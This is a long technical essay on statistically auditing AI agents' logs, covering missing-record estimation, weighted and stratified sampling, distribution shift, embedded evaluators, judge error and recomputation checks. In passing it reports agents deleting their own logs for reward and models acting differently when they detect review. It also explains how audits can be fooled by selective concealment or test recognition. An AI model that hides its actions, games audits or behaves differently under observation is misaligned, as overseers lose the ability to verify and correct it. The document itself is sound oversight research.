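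Telemetry caught 540 of the 600 actions in the end state, or 90%. If it caught 90% of all actions, the total is 900/0.9, or 1,000. The two records together contain 900 + 600 − 540 = 960 different actions, so an estimated 40 are in neither. The direct formula gives the same answer:

missing = (only in telemetry × only in end state) / in both = 360 × 60 / 540 = 40.

An ordinary 95% interval for the total runs from about 983 to 1,017. To be safe, the auditor should use the upper end. If 1,017 actions took place and 960 are on record, 5.6% are missing. If at most 1% of the recorded actions are violations and every missing action is counted as one, the overall bound is about 6.5%.

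The estimate assumes that the actions telemetry missed are as likely to show up in the end state as the actions it recorded. The end state shows 540 of the 900 actions in telemetry, or 60%, and 60 that telemetry missed. If those 60 are also 60% of what telemetry missed, it missed 100, and 40 are in neither record. But if they are only 30%, telemetry missed 200, and 140 are in neither. The auditor would see the same numbers in both cases and would estimate that 40 actions are in neither record.

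### A test with real losses

Theodoro tested the method on a system whose logs actually lost records. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions without sharing a counter. The estimator could use the programs' telemetry, the access logs of the systems they called, and the end state. A separate ledger kept the true count, which was not given to the estimator. In the main test, Theodoro shut down the software that delivered the telemetry and access logs and restarted it 15 to 45 seconds later. Each run had between 316 and 353 actions, and on average 6.8% of them were in no log.

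The estimator combined the telemetry and access logs into one list and compared it with the end state. It used a wider interval than usual because an outage removes many records at once. Theodoro set the pass mark in advance. The results had to show, with 95% confidence limits, that the interval contained the true total in at least 90% of runs.

The interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%, with confidence limits of 94.4% and 98.5%, so the method passed. But Theodoro had planned 300 runs and excluded 23 for technical faults such as late calls or mismatched clocks. Theodoro had also committed in advance to reporting the result with all 23 counted as failures. That result is 269 of 300, with limits of 85.7% and 92.6%, which changes the verdict to "not shown". A later check found that 20 of the 23 runs had full records and that the interval contained the true total in 19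 of them, which would make the score 288 of 300.

The 97% figure is probably fairer, because most of the faults happened around times when the test laptop went to sleep or was on battery power, and some runs without any outage had faults in the same period. A more serious concern is that the runs were not independent, since each drew its 24 sessions from the same pool of 72. Theodoro could not establish whether the method would still pass after allowing for this.

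Without the end state, the interval contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed records from both of the other logs. With the end state included, the estimate's median error was about 4 actions, compared with 14 for counting gaps in sequence numbers and 22 for simply merging the logs. The estimate was closer to the truth than the gap count in 223 runs.

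In seven of the eight runs that the interval got wrong, it was too low by one to five actions. These errors are the dangerous ones for an auditor, because they make the logs look more complete than they were. The median interval was also 32 actions wide, nearly a tenth of a typical run, which is far too imprecise for a claim of "fewer than 1%". A longer log should give an interval that is narrower in proportion to the run, but it would not correct a false assumption about what the logs miss.

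### When the estimate fails without warning

In four earlier studies, Theodoro recorded live agents working through queues of tickets, such as customer orders. The logs were complete, so Theodoro could remove records under different rules and see how often the 95% interval still contained the true total.

| Problem | Interval contained the true total | Without the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records by what they did instead of by exact ID, office tasks | 89.3% | 94.8% |
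| The same, infrastructure tasks | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| Logs had one entry for a whole script of actions | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| Logs lost all of a script's records together | 46.9% | 95.2% |
| Logs lost blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 55.9% | 95.2% |
| Losses were 20% more common for actions the end state couldn't show | 18.7% | 95.2% |

The last result is the most worrying because the intervals were barely wider than normal, so an auditor would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Bad identifiers also made the intervals unreliable. When 5% of the lines in all three logs were duplicates, the interval contained the true total only 9.4% of the time, and when 5% were forgeries, it never did.

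Theodoro draws six conditions from the five studies:

1. The auditor has no counter that covers every action. An auditor who has one should use it instead.
2. Records of the same action have exact matching identifiers, which the model can't change.
3. At least two logs list every action separately, whatever route it takes, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
4. At least one record is of a different kind from the others, as the end state is from telemetry.
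5. Actions that the other logs all lost are as likely as the rest to appear in that record.
6. The interval is wide enough to allow for losses that come in blocks.

An auditor has to check these conditions by studying how the system works, because the estimate looks much the same whether or not they hold. The live test met the conditions together but didn't test them one at a time. For the fifth condition, the end state showed 59.6% of the actions that both other logs had lost and 60.4% of the rest. These averages are reassuringly close, but individual runs varied much more.

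In the live test, nobody removed records on purpose. Theodoro cites other research in which agents deleted parts of their own logs when asked, and sometimes without being asked when doing so increased their reward. Anyone who chooses which actions to hide can easily break the fifth condition, so the method is better suited to accidental losses than to suspected concealment.

An auditor can allow for some dependence between the records by multiplying the estimated number of missing actions by a safety factor. When Theodoro tried this on the live runs, intervals with a factor of up to 1.5 contained the true total in 271 of 277 runs. In the two-log example, that factor raises the upper estimate of missing actions from 40 to 60, before allowing for sampling error. But if the end state showed only 30% of what telemetry missed, the auditor would need a factor of 3.5. The certificate should state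 the factor, because the auditor can't tell from the logs whether it was large enough.

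## Whether the logged part can stand for the whole

Theodoro's method estimates how many records a system lost by accident. Developers also leave records out on purpose, to save storage or protect privacy. A developer may keep a random 1% of its agents' traces, or only the conversations that a safety filter flagged, and may keep nothing from certain customers.

An auditor who samples such a log usually wants to draw conclusions about more than the log, and each wider conclusion needs its own support.

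| Conclusion | What supports it | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| From the sample to the log | The auditor's random draw | The developer chooses which records the auditor reads |
| From the log to everything that happened that month | A known chance that each action entered the log, or a trusted limit on how many didn't | Some actions had no chance of entering it |
| From that month to later months | Evidence that the model, its users and its instructions are the same | The developer releases a new model |

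An auditor who read the whole log would eliminate sampling error, but would know no more about unlogged actions or next month's activity than one who read a random sample.

### Logs that are partial by design

Suppose the agents took 10 million actions in a month. The developer kept records of every action its filter flagged and a random 1% of the rest, except that it kept nothing from customers with a no-retention contract. For simplicity, assume the auditor reads every record in the log.

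| Group | Actions | Chance of being kept | Records in the log | Violations found | Each record counts as | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200,000 | 100% | 200,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| Not flagged | 9,300,000 | 1% | 93,000 | 93 | 100 | 9,300 |
| Exempt customers | 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No weight exists | Unknown |

In the log, 20,093 of 293,000 records are violations, or 6.9%. That rate is far too high for the whole month, because the developer kept all of the suspicious actions and few of the others. Applying the weights in the table gives an estimate of 29,300 violations in 9.5 million actions for the first two groups, or 0.31%.

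Each item's weight is 1 divided by its inclusion probability, the chance that it enters the sample. An unflagged action has a 1% chance of entering this log and counts as 100 if it does, so on average it counts once. If the auditor reads one in 50 of the unflagged records, the two chances multiply to 0.02% and each record read counts as 5,000.

An exempt customer's action has no chance of entering the log, so it contributes nothing to the estimate. Weighting the logged actions cannot fix this, because the log would be the same whether none or all of the 500,000 exempt actions broke the policy. Across all 10 million actions, the violation rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 5.3%.

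Random checks for tampering have the same limitation. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which concerns outsourced fine-tuning of language models, calculates the chance of catching at least one bad step as

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …,

where each p is the chance of checking one of the bad steps. One of its tests divides a run into four blocks of 50 steps and checks each step with a probability of 2%, 5%, 8% or 5%, depending on the block. A provider who tampered with one step in each block would have an 18.6% chance of getting caught. A step with p = 0 multiplies the product by 1, so tampering with it adds no risk.

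If a developer keeps only flagged conversations, anything the filter missed has no chance of being sampled. Keeping a small random sample of the unflagged actions as well fixes this. In the example, the auditor has already found 20,000 violations among the flagged actions. If the claim is false for non-exempt customers, the unflagged actions must contain at least 75,000 more. A random sample of 370 unflagged records, all clean, is enough to rule that out at a 5% risk limit.

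Exempt customers account for 5% of the actions, which is too many to count them all as violations, so the auditor has to limit the claim to the other customers. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries, unlike monitoring training runs, affects users' privacy, so developers will probably keep offering some exemptions.

The auditor also needs to know that the 1% was chosen at random, because a developer could favor clean traces. To rule this out, the developer could commit to a hash of every action before a public random number decides which records to keep. The hashes for 10 million actions would take up only 320 megabytes.

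### Reading more of the suspicious records

Pinterest has used this kind of weighting every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates what share of each day's views went to posts that broke a given policy. Pinterest samples from a list of every post that someone saw that day. Posts with more views and higher risk scores are more likely to be selected, but every listed post has at least a small chance, even if no model has scored it. The calculation divides by each sampled post's chance of selection, so poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

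Uneven weights can reduce precision. Dobi and colleagues measure this loss by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If the auditor in the example reads 1,000 flagged records and 1,000 unflagged ones, the weights are 200 and 9,300, and the effective sample size is only about 1,040. But that formula doesn't account for the benefit of reading more records from the group with most of the violations. A direct calculation shows that the estimated number of violations from these 2,000 records is about as precise as an estimate from 3,080 records drawn with equal chances.

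The auditor can still look at the results at any time and stop early. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines language model labels for every item with human checks of a random sample, where each item's chance of selection is known. If the models flagged 3% of all items but 4% of the weighted sample, the sample probably contains too many bad items, and the method adjusts for that. Inaccurate model labels make the adjustment less useful, but they don't bias the estimate.

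### Separate draws from different kinds of traffic

A developer may log API requests (calls from customers' own software), agent actions and internal use by staff in three different systems. An auditor can draw a separate sample from each of these groups, which statisticians call strata.

Suppose the developer claims that fewer than 1% of all records in the three systems are violations, and that 60% of the records are API requests, 30% are agent actions and 10% are internal. If the claim is false, the auditor doesn't know where the violations are. They might make up 1% of the records in each system, or 10% of the internal records and none of the others.

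*Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) deals with this by testing every way the error could be split. For each split, the auditor measures the evidence against it from each sample and combines the results. The auditor certifies the claim only if the combined evidence is strong enough to rule out every split.

If the auditor keeps a running score for each kind of record, the evidence can be combined by multiplying the scores. Suppose the auditor draws 180 API records, 90 agent records and 30 internal records, all clean, and makes the largest allowed bets. The split of violations that is hardest to rule out has a 1% violation rate in each kind of record, and the combined score against it is 20.4, just enough for a certificate. If the auditor draws 190, 100 and 10, the hardest split puts every violation in the internal records, and the score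 against it is only 2.9. If the auditor draws no internal records, the score stays at 1.

Multiplying the scores works here because the draws are separate, so a bet on one system stays fair whatever happened in the others. Scores based on the same records can rise together by luck. Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026) explain in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* that auditors have to average such scores.

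The choice of test can matter more than how the results are combined. In a 2018 pilot in Kalamazoo, Michigan, auditors drew 8 of the 5,294 ballots that had individual machine records and 32 of the 22,372 that didn't. SUITE gave a measured risk of 3.7%. Stark reports that, on the same 40 ballots, multiplying scores from his ALPHA test gave 0.3%, while multiplying scores from another valid test gave 42%. The auditor therefore has to fix the method in advance, as well as the betting rule.

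A certificate for the total can be correct even when one stratum has a high violation rate. If 9% of the internal records were violations and the other systems had none, the overall rate would be 0.9% and the claim would be true. A regulator who cares about internal use should ask for a separate claim about it, which would take about 299 clean internal records instead of 30.

Freestone and colleagues consider a claim between these two, that a party won enough seats for a majority even if a few of its reported wins are wrong. A developer might similarly claim that at least eight of its ten products meet a standard. If that is false, at least three products fail, so the auditor multiplies the three lowest of the ten scores and certifies the claim when the result reaches 20. A score of about 2.7 for every product would be enough, although the certificate wouldn't show which products complied.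 In simulations based on India's 2014 election, this approach cut the number of ballots needed by a factor of almost 1,000 compared with confirming every reported win.

### Many actions from few sessions

An auditor may have to read a whole session to judge one agent action in it. The auditor may then be tempted to draw ten sessions, judge all 100 actions in each, and count them as a sample of 1,000.

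Actions in the same session tend to be alike because they have the same user, task and instructions. In the extreme case, every action in a session breaks the policy or none does. If 1% of sessions are bad, ten random sessions will all be clean about 90% of the time, however many actions they contain. The chance that 1,000 separately drawn actions are all clean is about 0.004%.

Most cases are less extreme. If the auditor reads m actions from each session, and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then k actions are worth about

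k / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

separate ones. For ten sessions of 100 actions, a ρ of 0.01 already cuts 1,000 actions to about 500, and a ρ of 0.1 cuts them to 92. With a ρ of 1, they are worth ten. This loss comes from drawing whole sessions, and an auditor who draws single actions from the whole log avoids it.

Election audits have the same problem when they draw whole batches of ballots. Karov and Naor note that these audits typically need more ballots, partly because errors may be more common in some batches than in others. Stark compares the expected sample sizes for two real contests at a 5% risk limit, assuming the reported results are right. Both methods use the reported totals for each batch.

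| Contest | Drawing single ballot cards | Drawing whole batches |
|---|---|---|
| President, California, 2020 | 70 | 26,700 |
| Secretary of State, Georgia, 2022 | 1,380 | 103,300 |

California had 21,346 batches averaging about 830 ballots each, so 26,700 ballots is only about 32 average batches. Compared with sampling single cards, the auditors would read hundreds of times as many ballots but make fewer independent draws.

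An auditor who has to read whole sessions can make the claim about sessions rather than actions. If 299 randomly drawn sessions contain no violations, the auditor can certify that fewer than 1% of sessions had one. That doesn't limit the share of actions that broke the policy, because a few very long sessions might contain most of the actions. Giving longer sessions a higher chance of selection can correct for this.

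Researchers who test agents already make a similar allowance. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) measures how often agents that keep working on a task break rules. It tests each model on 194 tasks, made up of two variants of each of 97 scenarios. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios 10,000 times, which keeps related tasks together. Treating the tasks as unrelated could have made the results look more precise than they were.

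### When next month is different

To apply April's result to May, the auditor has to assume that the agents will work under the same conditions. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) states such an assumption for a monitor that learns what normal responses look like during a trusted period. The monitor's guarantee holds only if the model, mix of prompts, hardware and serving software stay the same after that period.

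A change in users alone can make a claim false. Suppose that in April 95% of agent actions were office tasks, with a violation rate of 0.2%, and 5% were coding tasks, with a rate of 2.2%, so the overall rate was 0.3%. If coding grows to 40% of actions in May and the agents behave as before on each kind of task, the overall rate rises to 1%, and the claim that fewer than 1% of actions are violations becomes false.

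An auditor who knows the new mix can reweight April's results to predict this. But if the developer releases a new model in May, none of its actions could have entered April's sample, so reweighting cannot represent them. New instructions or tools can cause the same problem. A certificate should therefore name the model version, standing instructions and tools it covers, and lapse when any of them changes. If a change comes mid-month, the auditor can treat the records before and after it as separate strata.

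Repeating the audit every month avoids having to predict, but a developer whose claim was false all year would have up to a 46% chance of getting at least one certificate from 12 audits. A regulator should look at all 12 results, including any refusals to certify.

A model may also act differently if it detects a review, so even a large random sample of test transcripts may be a poor guide to ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among its reasons why testing only the finished model is not enough. Zhu, Zuo and Sun's *Blindfold* (2026) shows that estimates from random audits of real work are reliable only if the agent can't tell before it acts whether an audit will follow, so audits after the fact are generally safe.

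When an auditor samples last month's log, the agents can't adjust their behavior to the draw because they have already acted. But if the developer knows in advance that only April will be audited, it can run its agents more cautiously that month. The auditor could instead choose the month at random after the year ends, although the developer would then have to keep a year of logs.

### What outside reviewers can examine now

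On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. METR had already run a pilot in February and March with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

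Even when an auditor has wide access, readers may not be able to check the result. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Redactions would matter less in a sampling audit, as long as the size of the log, the selection rule and the number of violations stayed public. Readers could then check the statistics without seeing the records, though they would have to trust METR's judgment of each one.

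In November, OpenAI announced its own program. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access varies:

- **Apollo Research:** a team of six will spend four months studying models during training, evaluation and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR:** it will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR use saved models, recorded attempts and monitoring records from that run, and set its own priorities.
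- **Transluce:** its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI decides on any request for more, and that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.
- **Goodfire:** it will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

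Even with full access to the logs, sampling would work poorly for some of these claims. Apollo will assess, among other things, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and a small random sample can't show that something never happened.

Critics have focused on the assessors' limited access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said the assessors' scopes are very narrow and none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also said only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who can point out what reviewers are missing. Access to employees matters for a sampling audit too, because an employee may know about a system whose logs aren't on the auditor's list. OpenAI responded that it expects to deepen its relationships with the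 assessors over time.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, has proposed four assurance levels for them, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification meant to withstand deception by the developer. A sampling audit at the highest level would probably need a complete list of records from a source the developer does not control.

Published accounts of an outside reviewer drawing a random sample from a defined log of a developer's AI activity are hard to find. Transluce's announcement doesn't mention a random draw, and neither do the terms for METR that Mowshowitz quotes. METR may be well placed to try a random draw, since a single training run has a fixed set of recorded attempts and METR can choose its own analyses. It would need a trusted count of those attempts and a public random number.

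Pinterest's daily sample is a closer match because it comes from a defined list with known selection probabilities. However, Pinterest draws the sample itself, samples posts rather than AI actions, and keeps the actual violation rates for sensitive policies confidential.

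## Whether a sampled record is true, and who checks it

Drawing more records does not fix false records or mistakes made in checking them. Suppose the auditor draws a record of an email that an agent sent to a customer, and the record lists a manager's approval. The manager may never have approved the email. Or the record may be accurate, but the person or model checking it may fail to notice that the email misled the customer.

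### Paper that a machine marked

Election specialists have faced the problem of false records in their dispute over ballot-marking devices. A voter picks candidates on a touchscreen, and the device prints a paper ballot for a scanner to read. In 2020, about a fifth of registered US voters lived in places that used only these devices, according to *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?* (2022).

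*Evidence-Based Elections* (Appel and Stark, 2020) argues that no audit can limit the risk when ballot-marking devices print the ballots, because a hacked device could show the voter's choice on the screen and print a different one. Voters can read the printout, but few read it carefully. In a mock election reported in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues), the devices altered one vote on each ballot, and only 7% of voters noticed.

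Suppose a hacker switches 5% of the votes in one contest and 7% of the affected voters notice. Appel and Stark calculate that 4.65% of the votes stay switched, while about 1 voter in 285 complains. Officials can't tell whether those voters are right, mistaken or lying, and would be unlikely to cancel an election over so few complaints. A full hand count would confirm the hacked result. In *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) acknowledge that voters also make mistakes with a pen, but only the device can also be hacked or have bugs.

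In *On the security of ballot marking devices*, Wallach (2019) defends the devices, partly because many voters with disabilities can't mark paper by hand. He agrees that a hacked device could print false ballots, but thinks officials can catch this during the election. Auditors would visit machines while voting is under way, enter choices from a script, check that the printed ballot matches, and keep that ballot out of the ballot box. If the machines alter 1% of ballots, 500 tests have a 99.3% chance of catching at least one altered ballot. A failed test is also much better evidence than a voter's complaint, because the auditor has a record of the choices entered.

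Wallach also wants officials to track how many printed ballots voters hand back. In a county with 1.2 million ballots, a hacker could move the margin by at most 0.3 percentage points before the number of returned ballots looked abnormal, even if only 10% of affected voters noticed a change.

Stark objects that a hacker could alter only the ballots of people who vote slowly or use large type, so testers would have to imitate every such group. Wallach replies that officials could model voters' habits from past elections. He concedes that small contests are harder to protect. If a hacker altered 400 ballots in one town, 300 tests spread across a county with 1.2 million voters would have only about a 10% chance of catching an alteration.

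*Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) found that voters who check their printouts detect changes more often than the low overall detection rate suggests. Of 108 people in a mock election, only 25 looked at the printout, but 19 of those 25 found a change. Reminders raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%. More checking would make Wallach's count of returned ballots more sensitive, but a complaint still wouldn't prove that the machine was at fault.

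### Logs written by the system under audit

An ordinary agent log is like a machine-marked ballot that the voter never checks. The developer's software takes the action and writes the record of it, and a commitment shows only that nobody changed the record afterward. If half of all violations produced records that looked compliant, a true violation rate of 1.8% would appear in the log as 0.9%, and an auditor who read all 10 million records without error could still certify a false claim.

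Wallach's live tests have a fairly direct counterpart in AI log audits. The auditor gives the agents tasks through an ordinary customer account, observes what they do, and compares their actions with the log. If 299 tested actions all have true records, the auditor can conclude at a 5% risk limit that fewer than 1% of records are false. This assumes that the tests resemble ordinary work and that the developer's software can't recognize them.

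Stark's objection is more serious for agents than for ballots, because the records most likely to be false are the ones about violations. If 1% of actions are violations, 299 ordinary tests will include only about three, so they reveal little about how accurately the log records violations. The auditor would need to set up tasks in which the agent is likely to break the policy, using accounts where a violation does no harm.

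Outsiders may also have a record of what the agent did. A customer has the email it sent, and a bank has its own record of a payment, so the auditor can ask for that record whenever the sample includes such an action. The effect of reminders on voters suggests that asking a customer about one particular email will work much better than waiting for complaints. But usually no outside record shows whether a manager read a request before approving it.

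### When the check misses violations

Appel and Stark report that in Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, only about 1 vote in 10,000 was too ambiguous for the state's canvassing board to interpret. People and models will make far more mistakes when they judge an agent's conduct, and the auditor has to allow for those mistakes.

Suppose the records are true but the check misses 20% of violations. A true violation rate of 1% then appears as 0.8%. The chance that k sampled records all look clean is 0.992^k, which falls below the 5% risk limit at 373 records, compared with 299 for a perfect check. If the true rate were 1%, an auditor who planned to stop at 299 clean records would wrongly certify the claim about 9.1% of the time, nearly twice the risk limit. If the check misses half of the violations, the auditor needs 598 clean records.

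False records cause the check to miss more violations. If 90% of violations have true records and the check catches 80% of those, it catches 72% of all violations, and the auditor needs 415 clean records. The auditor can measure the check's errors by having someone reread the same records, but needs live tests or outside copies to estimate the 90%.

The check can also wrongly flag an action that complied. These false alarms never make a false claim easier to certify, but they can make a true one nearly impossible to certify. If the check wrongly flags 2% of compliant actions, a sample of 299 from a developer with no violations will contain about six false alarms on average, and has only a 0.24% chance of containing none.

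An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them. Let v be the true violation rate, c the share of violations that the check catches, and f the share of compliant actions that it wrongly flags. The share of records it flags is

flagged = v × c + (1 − v) × f,

so

v = (flagged − f) / (c − f).

With c = 80% and f = 2%, a check that flags 2.078% of records implies a true violation rate of 0.1%.

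At such low rates, the correction is very sensitive to f. Suppose 1% of the actions, or 100,000, are violations, and the auditor believes f is 2% when it is really 1.2%. The check flags 1.988% of records, and the formula gives a violation rate slightly below zero.

### A second check on a subsample

The auditor doesn't have to assume the error rates if a better judge re-checks some of the records. Suppose a model reads all 10 million records and flags 239,000. Experts then read random samples of the flagged and unflagged records.

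| | Flagged by the model | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 239,000 | 9,761,000 |
| Read by experts | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Violations the experts find | 167 | 3 |
| Estimated violations in the group | About 39,900 | About 9,800 |

The log contains an estimated 49,700 violations, or 0.5% of the total. The model flagged about 39,900 of them, or roughly 80%. Its other 199,100 flags were false alarms, affecting about 2% of compliant actions.

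These 4,000 readings estimate the violation rate about as precisely as 12,300 expert readings would without the model. The catch rate is much less certain because it depends on only three missed violations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 95%. The sample supports a statement about this log, but it would be risky to assume the same 80% catch rate for next month's log.

When experts disagree with each other about a record, the cautious rule for a certificate is to count it as a violation, as with a record the developer can't produce. If they disagree about 1% or more of the records, the policy is too vague to support a claim of "fewer than 1%".

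### A judge that does worse on some records

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows how badly the correction for a judge's errors can fail when an evaluator measures the error rates once and reuses them. The judges in the study are models that decide whether agents completed their tasks. A judge may make more errors on long or complicated sessions, and some agents produce more of those sessions than others.

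Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with expert verdicts. In that analysis, three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of sessions, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that length alone may not explain the drop.

The same thing could happen with violations. Suppose a judge catches 90% of them in short sessions and 40% in long ones. If 80% of the violations in the test set were in short sessions, the judge's measured catch rate would be 80%, and the auditor would plan for 373 clean records. If 80% of the violations in the real log are in long sessions, the judge catches only half of them. With a true violation rate of 1%, the claim would then pass about 15% of the time.

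Ameur and colleagues derive the size of the resulting error. In the notation above, with c₀ and f₀ as the rates from the test set and c and f as the real rates for this agent, the corrected violation rate is too high by

[v × (c − c₀) + (1 − v) × (f − f₀)] / (c₀ − f₀).

A negative result means the estimate is too low. If v is 1%, a change in the false-alarm rate matters 99 times as much as an equal change in the catch rate. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote isn't a reliable remedy, because where the judge is usually wrong, voting makes it wrong more often.

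Their remedy is to have people check a random part of the very records under audit. For each record, a model predicts the probability m that it is a violation. A person reads it with a known probability φ. The record then contributes

m + (R/φ) × (Y − m),

where R is 1 if a person read it and 0 otherwise, and Y is the person's verdict, 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. If people read a tenth of the records, each of their corrections counts ten times. On average, this cancels the model's errors however bad the model is, provided that the prediction for a record never uses that record's own verdict.

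In simulations with four agents, repeated 250 times, the reused correction gave estimates of an agent's success rate that were off by an average of up to 24.5 percentage points, depending on the agent. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the four agents correctly. With random human checks, the average error for each agent stayed below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

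Measuring the judge's errors separately for each type of session still left a typical error of 7.7 points, even with 48 types and 4,800 expert labels. Randomly checking 12% of the target agent's own sessions cut that error to about 2 points. Using three judges without human labels was also unreliable when the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

### Stopping early with an imperfect judge

The auditor may want to watch the results and stop when they are clear. Ameur and colleagues prove that random human checks can be combined with the betting method. For any candidate rate θ, they define

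W = m − θ + (R/φ) × (Y − m).

If θ is the true rate, W averages zero, so bets in either direction are fair. The resulting confidence sequence (a range for the true rate) is valid whenever the auditor looks at it, even if the auditor changes the checking probabilities during the audit.

In 200 simulated audits of up to 3,000 sessions each, this range contained the true rate throughout the audit 99.5% of the time. Ordinary 95% intervals, recalculated after every session, did so only 53.5% of the time, though they were narrower at the end.

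The bets also have to be smaller than the lowest checking probability, because a single correction can be as large as 1/φ. If people read 10% of the records, the largest bet is just under 0.1, and each clean record raises the score against a 1% violation rate by at most 0.1%. The score reaches 20 after about 3,000 clean records, and people will have read about 300 of them. The model therefore saves no human reading when the log is clean, but it helps when the log contains violations and the model is reasonably good at finding them.

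The theorem requires a stable rate. Ameur and colleagues say this holds for one frozen agent working on independently drawn tasks, but not for an agent that receives updates, a mixture of agents, clustered tasks, or draws without replacement from a small benchmark. The auditor must also know each checking probability and choose it before seeing the verdict. An auditor of a closed log can meet the stability condition by drawing records at random with replacement, but not by reading them in the order they arrived, because each random draw has the same expected value whatever the agents did during the month.

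The main experiments used partly simulated data and no live model judges, and they treated the human verdicts as correct. If the experts all make the same mistake, checking more random records will not reveal it, so a certificate should state who judged the records and under what written instructions.

### Repeating the computation

An auditor can check some records without a judge. If a record states that a certain model produced a certain text from a certain input, the auditor can run the model again. Even if the record is true, the second run may not match exactly, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. For example, a computer that kept only three digits would round 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice would still give 100. Adding the two 0.4s first would give 100.8, which rounds to 101.

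In a language model, a tiny difference like this can change one token (a word or part of a word), and then everything after it. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, deal with this by making a high-precision reference run follow the tokens in the original response. At each step, they measure the distance between the two runs' probabilities for the next token, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

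With Llama 3 70B, the distance was above 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest runs, 1.7% when the provider used lower-precision arithmetic, and 11% when it secretly used a much smaller model. A response fails the check if too many of its steps are above a chosen distance. To set that distance and how many steps may exceed it, the provider runs the honest and lower-precision versions on the same test questions inside secure hardware. The auditor then picks the pair of limits that gives the fewest false alarms while still catching at least 5% of the lower-precision responses.

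This tolerance is so lenient that most lower-precision responses pass. In the experiments, the check caught 1.3% to 10.3% of them, and 42% to 99% of responses from a smaller model. Guo and colleagues estimate that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 honest response in 100,000. This figure is a statistical extrapolation, because they tested only thousands of responses and found no false alarms.

The auditor in this design poses as an ordinary customer and asks for a proof after receiving the response. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check catches 1% of the bad responses, auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching the provider. Guo and colleagues think a provider would gain little by cheating less often than that.

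A claim that fewer than 1% of responses are false is much harder to support. At the lowest measured catch rate, 1.3%, the auditor would need to audit about 23,000 responses without finding a failure. That rate came from Qwen3-32B, for which each proof took about 400 times as long as an ordinary response, so the proofs together would take as long as generating about 9.2 million ordinary responses.

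Anchuri and colleagues' method, which opens random paths through a committed calculation, takes far less computation per response. They check whole paths because differences between models tend to appear only in the later layers, so checking one random point could easily miss them. Their formal guarantee covers only the use of a model that behaves substantially differently, so it may not cover the use of a slightly less precise copy.

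### Repeating part of a training run

SciCheck and OVIG, the two designs that rerun random segments of training from committed checkpoints, face the same rounding problem. The table compares their results with IMMACULATE's, but the detection rates are per response for IMMACULATE, per whole run for SciCheck and per rerun segment for OVIG.

| System | What it compares | What it caught | Honest work rejected | Cost |
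|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMMACULATE | Probabilities of the next token | 1.3–10.3% of lower-precision responses, 42–99% from a smaller model | Estimated below 0.001% of responses | Service under 1% slower; each proof takes 400–900 times as long as a response |
| SciCheck | Model weights at the end of a segment | All runs with altered gradients or labels, 53–69% of runs with a tenth made up | 0–4.4% of runs | 1.5–2.3 times one retraining |
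| OVIG | Gradients at the end of a segment | All the common kinds of cheating tested | Up to 1.1% of segments | 14.3% more computation than unchecked training |

SciCheck measures how far the rerun ends from the committed result, as a fraction of the distance the weights moved during the segment. The verifier first trains its own model, reruns parts of that training, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error, with a small minimum. Most of the verifier's work is this extra training run. Checking ten segments of a submitted run then takes less than 1.5 seconds, though the models tested had at most 500,000 parameters.

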